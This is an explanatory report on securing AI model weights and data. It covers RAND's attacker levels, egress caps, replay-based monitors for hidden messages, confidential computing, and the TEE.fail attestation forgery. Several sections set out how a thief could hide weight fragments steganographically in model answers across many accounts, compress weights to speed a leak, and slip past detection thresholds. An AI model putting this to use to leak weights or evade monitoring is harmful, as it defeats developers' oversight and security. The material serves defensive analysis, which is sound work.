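# Protecting AI models and training data from theft and tampering: the technical measures and what they cost an attacker

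## What can be stolen or altered, and how the cost of an attack is measured

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights or parameters. Developers set the weights by training, in which a computer repeatedly runs the function on vast amounts of text, images or code, measures how far each prediction is from the right answer, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The weights are stored in an ordinary file, and anyone with a copy can run the model and change it.

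Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. RAND, an American policy research organisation, estimates in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that there are about four tokens for every three words. Inference means running a finished model to produce answers. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more selective body of data. It can turn a general predictor of text into an assistant, or be misused to remove the developer's restrictions. Quantisation means storing each weight in fewer bits, which makes the model somewhat less accurate. A model with one trillion weights fills 2 terabytes at the usual 16 bits per weight. At 4 bits it fills 500 gigabytes, which makes it easier to run and easier to smuggle out.

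"Architecture" has two meanings that matter to security. Machine-learning researchers use it for the design of the network: how many layers it has, how they connect and what each one computes. Security engineers use it for the layout of the system that runs the model, which the defender can choose: which machines hold the weights, what those machines connect to and who may log in. RAND considers the network's design harder to protect than the weights, because it is small enough for an engineer to memorize, many staff need to know it, and a thief might infer it from the weights.

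### The assets and the two harms

Weights are the most concentrated asset because they contain the result of all the money, data and computing spent on training. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against an estimated running cost of under half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, a thief with the file and suitable hardware could generate ten million tokens for about $50. These figures are for 2023 models, but the gap between the cost of training a model and the cost of running it is the reason to steal one. Models have arguably been stolen twice already, when a Meta language model leaked online in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral leaked in early 2024.

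Much training data comes from public web pages or commercial suppliers, so a developer often has no exclusive control over it to lose. Exceptions include private records and specially commissioned examples, which a thief may want for their own sake.

An attacker can also copy a model's abilities without accessing its files. In distillation, the attacker sends the model many questions and trains a second model on the answers. In model extraction, the attacker uses the answers to work out some or all of the original model's parameters.

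Developers' know-how, such as an unpublished training method, can also be stolen. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, point out that such ideas can leak through a casual conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Measures that rely on the size of the weights don't protect them.

An attacker can steal these assets or alter them. Theft leaves the original in place, so the developer may never notice. If someone changes the data, the weights or the code that runs them, the model no longer behaves as the developer believes it does. RAND's 2024 study covers only theft and deliberately excludes the poisoning of training data, so its scores and levels are of little use for judging how well a system resists alteration.

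### One model from data to deployment

A company building a language model might gather web pages, buy text and add private records from customers. Anyone who can publish a page that the company will collect has a chance to plant examples in the training set, and anyone who gets into the storage can copy the private records. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide to security controls for each phase of development, pairs encryption and access limits for stored data with hashes and digital signatures, which reveal whether someone has changed a dataset since its owner approved it.

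Training then takes place on a large cluster of graphics processors (GPUs), and the training software saves interim copies of the weights. Each copy is worth stealing, and RAND lists forgotten copies among the ways attackers could get the weights. Attackers can also compromise the software itself. They once slipped a malicious package into a pre-release version of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, that extracted sensitive data from the machines that installed it. Code with that access could also tamper with the model being trained.

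Next, researchers fine-tune and test the model. More people now work with the weights, and more copies exist. Someone who can add examples to the fine-tuning data or replace a file can change the model before its release.

In deployment, the company loads the weights onto servers that answer requests from the internet, usually through an API, an interface that lets customers' programs query the model. Ordinary encryption protects the weights on disk or in transit, but they must be decrypted before the processor can use them. Confidential computing is designed to protect them during use. LeftoverLocals, a flaw that researchers disclosed in January 2024, allowed one program to read GPU memory belonging to another on the same machine, possibly including weights or answers. Customers can also collect the model's answers for distillation, and an intruder who alters the serving code can remove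 a filter or substitute another model without changing the weights.

Some developers let other organisations run the model on their own premises, or publish the weights. Once the weights are public, guarding any particular copy is pointless, but the developer can still influence how easily a recipient can retrain the model for misuse and whether users can tell a genuine copy from an altered one.

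### RAND's routes, attackers and levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and searched for real cases, to identify ways of stealing model weights. It listed 38 attack vectors in nine categories. Four are common in corporate break-ins: running unauthorised code, abusing someone's credentials, breaking the access-control system, and bypassing it (through a misconfigured server or an unguarded backup, for example). A fifth covers attacks specific to AI, including extraction and distillation. The other four are unusual access to data or networks (such as wiretaps), physical intrusion, compromise of suppliers, and human intelligence, which ranges from bribery to placing an agent on the staff.

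RAND sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and named a security level after each. The classes apply to individual operations, so one government may mount operations in several classes.

| Class | People and time | Budget, up to | Starting position | An example | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | A hobbyist scanning the internet for unpatched servers | SL1 |
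| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | Own tools, no access | A freelance hacker sending fake login pages to staff | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; the insider has access instead | A criminal syndicate, or a disgruntled senior researcher | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, one year | $10 million | State resources, including legal cover and interception of communications | An intelligence agency on one of its standard operations | SL4 |
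| OC5 | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | State infrastructure built over decades | A leading state that has made one company's weights a top priority | SL5 |

A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely thwart" the corresponding class of attacker, or most of its operations. The wording for SL5 is weaker, requiring only that someone could plausibly claim the system thwarts most top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5. It also listed minimum measures for each level, but said the lists are neither a standard nor a compliance regime. Experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the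 five attacker classes unchanged in 2026.

RAND also scores the chance of success for every vector and class, from 1 (up to 20 percent) to 5 (over 80 percent). Social engineering, or tricking staff into giving up access, scores 3 for an amateur and 5 from OC3 upward. Bribery scores 1 for OC1 and OC2 but 4 for OC3. Model extraction stays at 1 until OC4 and reaches only 3 for OC5, and distillation scores only slightly higher.

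These numbers are rounded expert estimates for a hypothetical average technology company with roughly SL1 protection. An attack counts as a "success" if it directly helps the attacker towards the weights, even if it falls well short of obtaining them. RAND marked all five AI-specific vectors as liable to change very fast, and its experts disagreed about extraction, which some thought very easy and others obviously infeasible. The low scores for copying a model through its outputs are therefore the least reliable in the table.

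### What goes into the cost of an attack

Money is the easiest part of an attack's cost to quote, and some of the prices RAND lists are low. A phishing service that gets past common forms of two-step login costs $400 a month, and a USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device costs $180. A zero-day, a software flaw unknown to its vendor, sells for between $10,000 and $2.5 million.

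The time an attack takes matters separately from the money spent on it, because models become outdated. A defence that delays a theft by a year may leave the thief with a model that newer ones have surpassed, even if the thief spent very little.

Access or skill can make up for a lack of money. An insider may have no budget and no hacking experience, yet RAND puts insiders in the same class as a ten-person criminal team because it judges that defending against either takes a comparable investment. Ready-made toolkits let people with very little expertise probe a system for known flaws, but other methods, such as working out a secret key from a machine's power use or radio emissions, still require specialists.

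The chance of detection matters even when the attack would work. A thief who is detected may face prosecution, lose their route into the system, or reveal a zero-day vulnerability that would have worked against other targets. A defence that only detects attacks can therefore raise the cost of an attack, if someone responds before the weights are stolen.

The last factor is how much the stolen material is worth to the attacker. An encrypted file is worth nothing without the key. RAND's experts considered it an open question whether part of a model's weights is of any use. Anyone with the hardware can use stolen weights immediately, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that a stolen training method is useful only to an actor with enough computing power, data and engineers to apply it. A thief without these could still sell the method.

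All of these costs are lower for an attacker who has done it before. If a state spends $2 million developing an exploit and uses it against forty targets, the development cost is $50,000 per target. Using it again costs almost nothing, though it risks exposure. For this reason, RAND warns against treating the market price of an exploit as the cost of an attack by a state. Repeated attempts also raise the chance of success. An operation with a 20 percent chance of success, repeated ten times independently, succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

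### The cheapest open route

An attacker can usually choose among several routes to a developer's weights. In this example, a company has three, each with an invented price that combines time, skill and risk into one sum of money.

| Route | At present | Servers hardened | Stray copy deleted | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break into the inference servers | $2 million | $20 million | $2 million | $20 million |
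| Bribe an employee who can copy the weights | $400,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Take a forgotten copy from a research machine | $60,000 | $60,000 | closed | closed |
| Cost of the cheapest route | $60,000 | $60,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 |

Hardening the servers makes an attack through them ten times as expensive, but it doesn't raise the cost of stealing the weights, because a cheaper route remains. Deleting one file multiplies that cost by more than six. Hardening the servers raises it only when bribery costs more than $2 million, for instance because no single employee can copy the weights any longer. If the routes cost c₁, c₂, …, cₙ, the cost of the attack is the smallest of them, min(c₁, …, cₙ). RAND likewise notes that where a less secure copy exists, an attacker can still steal the weights however comprehensive the security is elsewhere.

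The minimum cost depends on who is attacking. The employee in the example needs no bribe to take the second route, and a foreign intelligence service may already have the exploit needed for the first.

An attacker has to complete every step of a route, so the cost of the route is the sum of the costs of its steps. A protective measure is therefore most useful on a step that many routes share. Anyone who steals weights over a network has to send a very large file through an outgoing connection, so a cap on that connection raises the cost of every network route. It does not stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building.

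### Three tests for a claimed defence

The evidence for particular defences varies widely in quality. A test is more informative if it uses an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with full knowledge of the defence, because a method that stops existing attacks may fail as soon as somebody studies it. The authentication algorithm in early GSM mobile phones was meant to keep its key secret, but attackers could recover the key by querying the algorithm repeatedly. For SL3, RAND advises assuming that some attackers have spent more time researching the system than its developers have.

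Results also depend on the size of the model tested. A model with one billion weights takes up 2 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and fits on a phone, while one with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes. An extraction attack that succeeds on the small model may need too many queries on the large one, and a protective technique that barely slows the small model may cost too much to run at full scale. An experiment on a small model can therefore overstate either the threat or the practicality of a defense, so it is weak evidence about a frontier system until someone repeats it at a larger size.

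Inventors and vendors who test their own defence tend to try the attacks they had in mind when they designed it, and they gain from a good result. Outsiders who gain from breaking the defence provide better evidence, if they have enough time and information to try properly. RAND's SL3 measures include such a test by an elite external team with substantial funding and access to the system's design and code.

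## Limiting how fast weights can leave a data centre

An egress limit is a cap on how much data may leave a server or a data centre in a given time. It helps protect weights because they are far larger than secrets such as passwords, which fit in a single message. A model with 1.8 trillion weights at 16 bits each fills 3.6 terabytes, as much as 1.2 billion answers of 500 words. Over an unrestricted 10-gigabit connection, a thief could copy all of it in 48 minutes. If the limit allows little more traffic than customers' answers need, the copying takes longer and the developer has more time to notice it.

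Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* why slowing a leak helps. Staff cannot stop a leak that finishes before they react. If it takes days or weeks, an incident team has a chance to step in, and if it takes months or years, the stolen model may be outdated by the time the leak finishes.

### Setting and enforcing a limit

To set a limit, the defender works out what data must leave the machines that hold the weights. Logs, monitoring data and engineers' remote sessions need little bandwidth, so tight caps on them do little harm, but answers to customers need far more. The cap belongs on separate network equipment, because an intruder who controls an inference server can switch off any limit set on that server. The same equipment can check that outgoing traffic has the expected format and block connections with unusual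 volume.

A large service gives a thief a lot of legitimate traffic to hide in. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, assume about 100 million daily users who each receive ten pages of text, or 3 terabytes a day in total. A thief who could fill that allowance would need only 1.2 days to take the 3.6-terabyte model. If traffic in the busiest hour is twice the average, a constant cap high enough for that hour leaves half of each day's allowance unused, and a thief could use that spare capacity. Rinberg and colleagues recommend letting a message out only if it matches an incoming request, which would remove much of the spare capacity. They also warn that an attacker who controls 10,000 servers could send one ten-thousandth of the weights from each, so a cap on every server is not enough without one on the total.

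When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced "preliminary" egress controls around the environments that hold its weights. These controls can block traffic when bandwidth use suggests a theft. Anthropic calls them "experimental", unlike most of the 100 or more other controls it introduced then. It expects to lower the bandwidth limits until stealing the weights before detection is very difficult, and it may eventually have to move the weights to networks with no outside connection. Anthropic does not publish the limits, so outsiders can't work out how long a theft would take. The security standard behind these controls does not cover attacks by states that target the company specifically, or by insiders who can get access to the systems that process the weights.

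Much of the defender's work is finding every route by which data leaves. Anthropic found that this forced it to understand its own data flows, which also helped its detection and response. It says it still has to reduce exceptions to its security controls and ways around them. Exceptions can make an egress limit fail, since a backup system with a generous allowance may become the easiest route out. Unusual volume reveals a theft only if the theft exceeds the limit.

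### How long a hidden theft would take

Brown and colleagues estimate how long such a theft would last. Their attacker has already broken into an inference server and can read the unencrypted weights, but can't carry a disk out of the building. Because the defender inspects outgoing traffic, the attacker opens many customer accounts and hides pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers to them, a practice known as steganography. The time needed, in days, is

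T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

Here M is the model's size in bits, and c is the fraction that remains after compression (1/32 for 32-fold compression). E is the number of bits each user receives per day, N is the number of accounts the attacker controls, and s is the share of the outgoing bits that can carry hidden data. If the defender has a fixed chance p of detecting the theft each day, the attacker finishes undetected with probability (1 − p)^T.

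For a model of 2.88 × 10¹³ bits, Brown and colleagues set N at 200,000, s at 0.1 and p at 0.001. Ten pages of text are 240,000 bits, so the accounts together receive 600 megabytes of hidden data a day, and extracting the uncompressed model would take 6,000 days. The table applies the formula to all four kinds of traffic they consider. The middle column assumes 4 bits per weight, which is already common for models in service.

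| What each user receives per day | Uncompressed | 4-fold compression | 32-fold compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days; 0.25% succeed | 1,500 days; 22% | 188 days; 83% |
| Text and one image | 118 days; 89% | 29 days; 97% | 3.7 days; 99.6% |
| Text, an image and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days; 99.4% | 1.5 days; 99.9% | 4.5 hours; over 99.9% |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours; over 99.9% | 56 minutes; over 99.9% | 7 minutes; over 99.9% |

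The success rates depend heavily on p, the daily chance of detection, which is a guess. At 0.1 percent a day, a defender would take about 1,000 days on average to notice an intruder. At 1 percent, the 188-day theft succeeds 15 percent of the time instead of 83 percent, but the 3.7-day theft still succeeds 96 percent of the time. The defender would need a 47 percent chance of detection each day to cut the shorter theft's success rate to 10 percent. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that they hold p constant however active the attacker is. This probably overstates the attacker's chances, because running 200,000 accounts and altering every answer sent to them should make detection more likely.

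The number of accounts is also a guess. Brown and colleagues set it at 0.2 percent of the assumed users, the most they think could escape suspicion. Halving the number of accounts doubles the time a theft takes. With 2,000 accounts, the compressed text-only theft takes 51 years and the one with images takes a year. Identity checks on customers may therefore slow a theft as much as a tighter cap would.

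The one-tenth value for s is based on published methods that hide up to 5 bits in an English word. The estimate uses the same share for images, sound and video, where it could be higher. The text figure doesn't account for a defender who checks the answers for hidden data. Ten pages a day was a rough estimate of chatbot use in 2024, and a service whose customers run programs that generate text all day would send more.

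Brown and colleagues also assume that part of a model is worth far less than the whole, which RAND's experts considered an open question. If the assumption is right, a developer can foil the theft by replacing the model halfway through, unless the thief has kept a complete copy on the compromised machines. The calculation leaves out the computing work needed to compress the weights on those machines, which the defender might notice.

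### How far a thief can compress the weights

A thief can compress a model so heavily that it is badly damaged, because the thief can repair it later, while an operator needs a compressed model that works straight away. Brown and colleagues tried this by replacing small groups of weights with the closest entries from a shared table, then retraining the reconstructed model on ordinary text. They tested the repaired model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25 percent.

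| Model | Bits per weight | Compression | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 | none | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 | none | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2 |
| | 1.5 | 11-fold | 48.5 |

Anyone who consults the original table should go by the bits per weight, because its "low compression" rows contain the most compressed models.

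The small model's results support the claim reasonably well. At 14-fold compression it lost 1.6 points, although its prediction of ordinary text suffered more, with the correct next token getting about a third less probability on average than before. The larger model's results do not support the claim, because at 11-fold compression it lost 22 points, about half of its margin over guessing. It was also retrained on far less text, 50 million tokens compared with 1 billion for a model about a fifth of its size. More retraining might close the gap, but Brown and colleagues haven't shown this. At 2.26 bits and above, their method did about as well on the larger model as AQLM, an existing technique for running models efficiently.

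Their most alarming figure is 160-fold compression of Llama-3-70B, to 0.1 bits per weight. They did not run full evaluations of that model, so the only support for the figure is the average squared difference between the original and reconstructed weights. A small difference is weak evidence that the model still works, because when the weights are tiny numbers, the errors will be tiny too, even if compression has destroyed most of the information in the weights.

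The theft estimate assumes 32-fold compression, or 0.5 bits per weight, which is more severe than anything in the Qwen tests. With the 14-fold compression that the small model survived, the text-only theft takes about 430 days and succeeds 65 percent of the time. The risk to a service that sends only text therefore depends heavily on whether a frontier model still works after such severe compression, and nobody has published a test at that size. If a service also sends images from the same servers, ordinary 4-fold compression is enough to shorten the theft to a month. A more dependable remedy, suggested by Brown and colleagues, is to generate images and speech on other machines, so that the servers holding the language model's weights send out only text. They also tried three ways of changing the weights to make them harder to compress, harder to reassemble or easier to trace.

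### Making legitimate traffic smaller

A developer could set a stricter upload limit if legitimate answers took up less space. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, suggested compressing model outputs when he proposed upload limits in 2024. Rinberg presents his group's experiments in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) as a continuation of that idea. The experiments use a small language model to predict each token of an answer. Likelier tokens get shorter codes, and a receiver with the same small model can recover the answer exactly.

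Standard compression software reduces text to about a third of its size, and earlier compressors built on language models reached about a tenth. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues adapted a small language model to the subject of the conversation, which halved the compressed size compared with the same model unadapted. They also asked the large model for a shorter version of its answer before compressing it, which reduced the size to 3 or 4 percent of the original without lowering answer quality on the programming and maths benchmarks they used.

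A cap set to the compressed size of the traffic would make theft ten to thirty times slower for a thief who uses the whole allowance. It would do much less against messages hidden in the choice of words, because lossless compression preserves that choice. Brown and colleagues count 48 bits per word, so compression to 7 percent leaves about 3.4 bits per word. That is the most a thief could hide in each word, and it is only about a third less than the 5 bits they assumed. Compressing a shortened answer would cut the hidden capacity about threefold.

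In a more radical scheme, a small model outside the protected servers drafts an answer and asks the large model ten yes-or-no questions about it, so only ten bits leave the servers for each answer. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues report that this closes 7 to 72 percent of the gap between the two models, but the small model achieved much of that by answering the questions itself. On 110 school maths problems that it had first got wrong, it corrected 23 percent with the large model's help and 19 percent without. On a set of competition problems it did better alone. The 72 percent comes from only 12 problems, and the small model corrected 67 percent of those unaided. A customer paying for the large model would lose most of its benefit.

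Exact compression and rewriting are more plausible in practice. Both put the small model's weights outside the egress limit and need the sender and receiver to compute identical probabilities. Computers don't do this reliably, because rounding makes the result of a long sum depend slightly on the order of additions, which changes with the load on a graphics processor.

### Replaying answers to find hidden messages

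The most direct check for hidden messages is to regenerate the model's answer and compare it with the original, but the same rounding noise complicates this. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software then picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Anyone with the same model, prompt and seed should get almost the same answer, so an attacker who changes words to carry data will produce a different one.

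In Rinberg and colleagues' proposed system, the gateway between the inference servers and the customers logs each prompt, answer and seed. A separate verification server then draws a random sample from the log. It runs each prompt and its answer through a trusted copy of the model in one pass, without regenerating the answer. This gives the probabilities at every position, and the server uses the seed to work out which token an uncompromised server would have picked. The pass uses the hardware three to ten times more efficiently than generating text. If 1 percent of answers carry hidden data, a sample of 460 answers has a 99 percent chance of including at least one.

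In experiments, about 98 percent of tokens were effectively fixed once the seed was known. For the rest, the server estimates how likely it is that rounding noise alone produced each token. Tokens above a chosen likelihood threshold count as safe. Those below it count as suspicious if the model ranked them among its top few candidates and as dangerous if it didn't. If k tokens would pass at some position, an attacker can convey at most log₂ k bits there. Adding up these amounts gives an upper limit on the total leak, whatever method the attacker uses.

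Rinberg and colleagues calculated the ceiling from 500 real chat prompts and four open models with 3 to 30 billion weights. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, it was below 0.5 percent of what the text could otherwise carry, so a theft would take at least 200 times as long. This assumes the thief would otherwise use the full capacity of every token, about 16 bits. Brown and colleagues assume a thief who hides only 5 bits per word, or 3.75 per token. Cutting this to 0.08 bits, half a percent of 16, would make the theft take about 47 times as long, extending their estimate for compressed weights and text-only traffic from 188 days to 24 years.

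Rinberg and colleagues give the false-alarm rate as below 10⁻², or 1 percent, in the abstract, but as 10⁻² percent, or 0.01 percent, in the list of contributions. The lower figure must be the intended one, because the graph behind the claim gives the rate as a percentage of tokens. Even at that rate, one honest token in 10,000 would count as dangerous, so about 5 percent of 500-token answers would contain one. Up to 0.5 percent of honest tokens may also count as suspicious, or two or three in each 500-token answer. The paper leaves the developer to decide how many such tokens should trigger an investigation.

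The ceiling holds only under certain conditions:

- The verification server runs the correct code, no intruder has reached it, and it does not itself give the weights a way out.
- The log records every request, answer and seed, and nobody can alter it unnoticed.
- The attacker can neither predict nor influence which answers the server will check.
- The attacker can't choose or bias the seeds.
- Nothing leaks by other means, such as the timing of answers, and nobody steals the hardware.

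Rinberg and colleagues allow outside customers to set random seeds in their main threat model, but warn in an appendix that the guarantees "degrade sharply" if an attacker can steer the random numbers. A developer would be wise not to let customers set seeds.

It's also uncertain how well the result carries over to a commercial service. The prompts came from ordinary users, and Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might find prompts that leave more tokens undetermined. When they repeated one prompt 1,000 times with a fixed seed, the answers from OpenAI's 4o-mini branched at about 5 percent of points, compared with 0.2 percent for a model on their own machines. They didn't test speculative decoding, a common way of speeding up generation, and their method covers only text. Developers who don't expect a theft still have a reason to install such a system, because it can also reveal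 faults. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues use the same comparison in *DiFR* (2026) to check whether a provider is running a model correctly.

A follow-up paper shows that the method's protection depends heavily on the rule for raising an alarm. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested an alarm that goes off at the first dangerous token. Over sequences of 250 answers, it went off for nearly all honest traffic and missed every attack by an intruder who didn't know the seed. Those attacks used only highly ranked tokens, so they produced suspicious tokens but no dangerous ones. They carried 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token, more than the 0.08 bits implied by the ceiling, although the thresholds may not have been the same. The ceiling therefore seems to depend on a defender who acts when suspicious tokens become more common. Rinberg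 and colleagues never proposed the first-token alarm, and the follow-up isn't an outside critique of their method, since Warr, who works at Anthropic, is an author of both papers.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues replace that alarm with a running score. They first measure how often honest answers differ from their replays, and by how much. The score rises when such differences are more frequent than expected and falls when they are not. They set the alarm so that the chance of any false alarm is at most 1 percent, however long the monitoring lasts. The score caught all the attacks made without the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and gave no false alarms. The guarantee holds only while the prompts, the model and the serving software stay the same as during the measurement, so a developer has to repeat the measurement after an update.

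An attacker who knows the seed can hide a leak better by altering only tokens on which honest servers also tend to disagree. The new alarm caught such a leak in every trial on Qwen3-32B, at 0.026 bits per token. It missed one in every trial on Qwen3-30B-A3B, where honest replays differ more, at 0.030 bits per token. At that rate, Brown and colleagues' 200,000 accounts would take about 60 years to receive the weights, even with 32-fold compression. Leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,400 tokens, slightly more than one of those accounts receives in a day. Rinberg and colleagues note that the key is all a thief needs after copying an encrypted backup from a less guarded system.

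## Keeping weights and data encrypted while a model runs

While a model runs on an ordinary server, its decrypted weights stay in memory, along with customers' prompts and the model's answers, so a thief who can read that memory doesn't need the decryption key. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, list four ways to reach the memory: through the host's operating system, through the hypervisor (the software that divides one physical server into several virtual machines), from another customer's virtual machine, or by physical access.

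Confidential computing runs the model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor whose memory the machine's owner and operating system should be unable to read or alter. It is most needed when a model runs on someone else's hardware. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes three parties with reason to distrust each other. The model's owner fears that the server operator will copy the weights, the operator fears that the owner's software is malicious, and the customer fears that either will read its data. A developer can also use a TEE in its own data centre to keep the weights from its administrators.

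### From an encrypted file to a running model

In NVIDIA's reference design, the operator receives only an encrypted copy of the weights. The decryption key stays on a separate server called the key broker.

The operator starts a confidential virtual machine, using Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. The central processor (CPU) encrypts whatever the virtual machine writes to main memory, using keys that the hypervisor and the host's operating system never hold. The operator can still shut the virtual machine down or refuse to start it.

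The GPU must also start in a confidential mode, which NVIDIA introduced with its Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and kept in the Blackwell generation (the B200 and B300). *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes this mode as extending the trust boundary from the CPU to the GPU. The GPU blocks outside access to a protected region of its memory and establishes session keys with the virtual machine. The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory directly, so the driver encrypts each batch of data and puts it in a shared area, called a bounce buffer, where the GPU retrieves it for decryption. This extra step causes much of the slowdown described below.

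Before the virtual machine gets the key, it has to prove what it is through attestation, a signed statement from hardware about which software has been loaded. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes both halves of the process. On the Intel side, the processor records measurements of the software the virtual machine loaded at startup. The quoting enclave, a protected Intel program on the same server, signs these measurements. Its signing key is signed by the Provisioning Certification Key, which Intel certifies.

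To check an NVIDIA GPU, software in the virtual machine sends it a number that is used only once. The GPU returns the number in a signed report on its state, so nobody can pass off an old report as new. The GPU creates the signing key when it boots and certifies it with a second key that NVIDIA builds into the chip. The verifier checks that NVIDIA has not revoked any of the certificates, then compares every measurement in the report with NVIDIA's published reference values.

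If everything matches, the broker releases the decryption key into the protected memory. The virtual machine decrypts the weights there, passes them to the GPU through the encrypted channel and starts answering requests. NVIDIA says this check typically happens once, at startup, so it adds no delay to individual answers. But the signed statement describes the software as it was at launch, so it remains valid even if an intruder later exploits a flaw in the serving program.

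### Setting conditions for the key

In September 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for releasing decryption keys. It is for developers whose customers insist on running a model on infrastructure the customer controls. The developer signs a set of conditions, and the weights stay encrypted until the customer's machine proves that it meets them.

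Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes how the program that will run a model gets the key to its encrypted weights. The program asks the broker for a single-use challenge. The CPU, and the GPU if the developer requires it, produce evidence that ties together the challenge, a measurement of the running program and a transport key. The broker checks the certificates and signatures, whether they have been revoked, and whether the evidence is fresh. It then encrypts the weights' key so that only the attested program can decrypt it. The developer can withdraw access later, but an intruder who has already copied the key will still have it.

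The standard is a developer preview with 91 public tests, all of which use made-up certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of the GPU. The public demonstration runs both the broker and the model's side in one ordinary Python process, with a placeholder key. Passing the tests shows that the code reaches the right decision on invented evidence, but not that the protection works on a real machine. OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. A developer would still have to repeat that test on the hardware it plans to use.

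An attacker who has extracted a genuine chip's signing key can produce valid signatures that the broker cannot distinguish from the chip's own.

### Forging attestation for under $1,000

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues extracted such a key from a fully updated Intel server by exploiting a weakness in how server processors encrypt memory. If a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the encrypted version is the same both times. Intel's earlier protection for personal computers did not have this weakness, but it covered only 512 megabytes of memory. Intel gave up that protection to cover as much as a terabyte.

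The researchers built an interposer, a small circuit that sits between a memory module and the motherboard, and recorded the traffic with an outdated logic analyser. They could not decrypt the traffic, but they could recognise repetitions in it. When Intel's certification software signs something, it fills a table in memory with calculated values, then looks up entries in an order that depends on a secret number. The researchers matched each lookup to an entry in the table, which let them reconstruct the secret number from a single signing operation and use it to derive the Provisioning Certification Key.

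Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The researchers built theirs for less than $1,000, using second-hand parts, tweezers and a simple soldering iron. That is within the budget of the weakest class of attacker on RAND's scale, but an amateur at that level would lack the access and the skill. The attacker has to fit the interposer inside the server and control the server's operating system. The researchers modified its kernel to route the target data to the one memory channel they could observe, forced the processor to fetch the data from memory, and timed the protected program's execution to match their recording.

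With the extracted key, they could sign false TDX statements for software running on any computer, even an unprotected one. They also presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, so their unprotected programs passed NVIDIA's check too. A weight thief therefore doesn't need to touch the server that runs the model. The thief could extract a key from a server they own, then use it on an unprotected machine to ask the broker for the decryption key. If the broker accepts any genuine Intel processor, it would grant the request and see no sign that anything was wrong. Revoking the stolen key helps only after someone discovers which chip it came from.

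Better protection for the attestation key would not be enough, because Chuang and colleagues also took a private key from a blockchain network's protected program without using the attestation key. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, they extracted signing keys from a program in a confidential virtual machine. AMD had added a feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but it did not prevent this because it does not hide traffic on the memory bus.

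Intel and AMD regard physical attacks as out of scope because they expect the data centre operator to keep intruders away from the machines. Intel has indicated that it cannot fix the memory encryption in current processors with a microcode update, so Chuang and colleagues expect the attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future. They describe two responses, which some blockchain projects are now adopting. One is to verify that the machine is in a secure cloud facility. The stricter one is to release secrets only to individual processors known to be in a secure place.

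Both responses require some trust in the operator, which the hardware was supposed to make unnecessary. This matters little to a developer that uses its own guarded data centre, but a great deal when the model runs on the premises of a customer, who has physical access and can also control the operating system. OPAQUE designed its standard for this situation.

### Whether the GPU encrypts its own memory

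The TEE.fail researchers tapped main memory, but a running model's weights are mostly in the GPU's memory. Sources disagree about whether Blackwell chips encrypt that memory or only control access to it. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the vendor Confidential.ai, say the weights stay encrypted there. Yin and Wang (2026), who work for another vendor, Phala, say in *The Serialized Bridge* that the GPU relies on a firewall and does not encrypt the memory's contents. Phala's software was among the products the TEE.fail researchers broke.

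According to NVIDIA's release notes, the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell product, encrypts its traffic with external memory chips in the single-GPU mode it uses. Sources still disagree about whether the B200 and B300, whose memory is stacked inside the same package as the processor, also encrypt their memory traffic. Yin and Wang found that in confidential mode, a B300 ran matrix multiplication at 99.8 percent of its normal speed and a memory access test at 91 percent. Neither result rules out encryption, because dedicated circuits can encrypt data with little delay.

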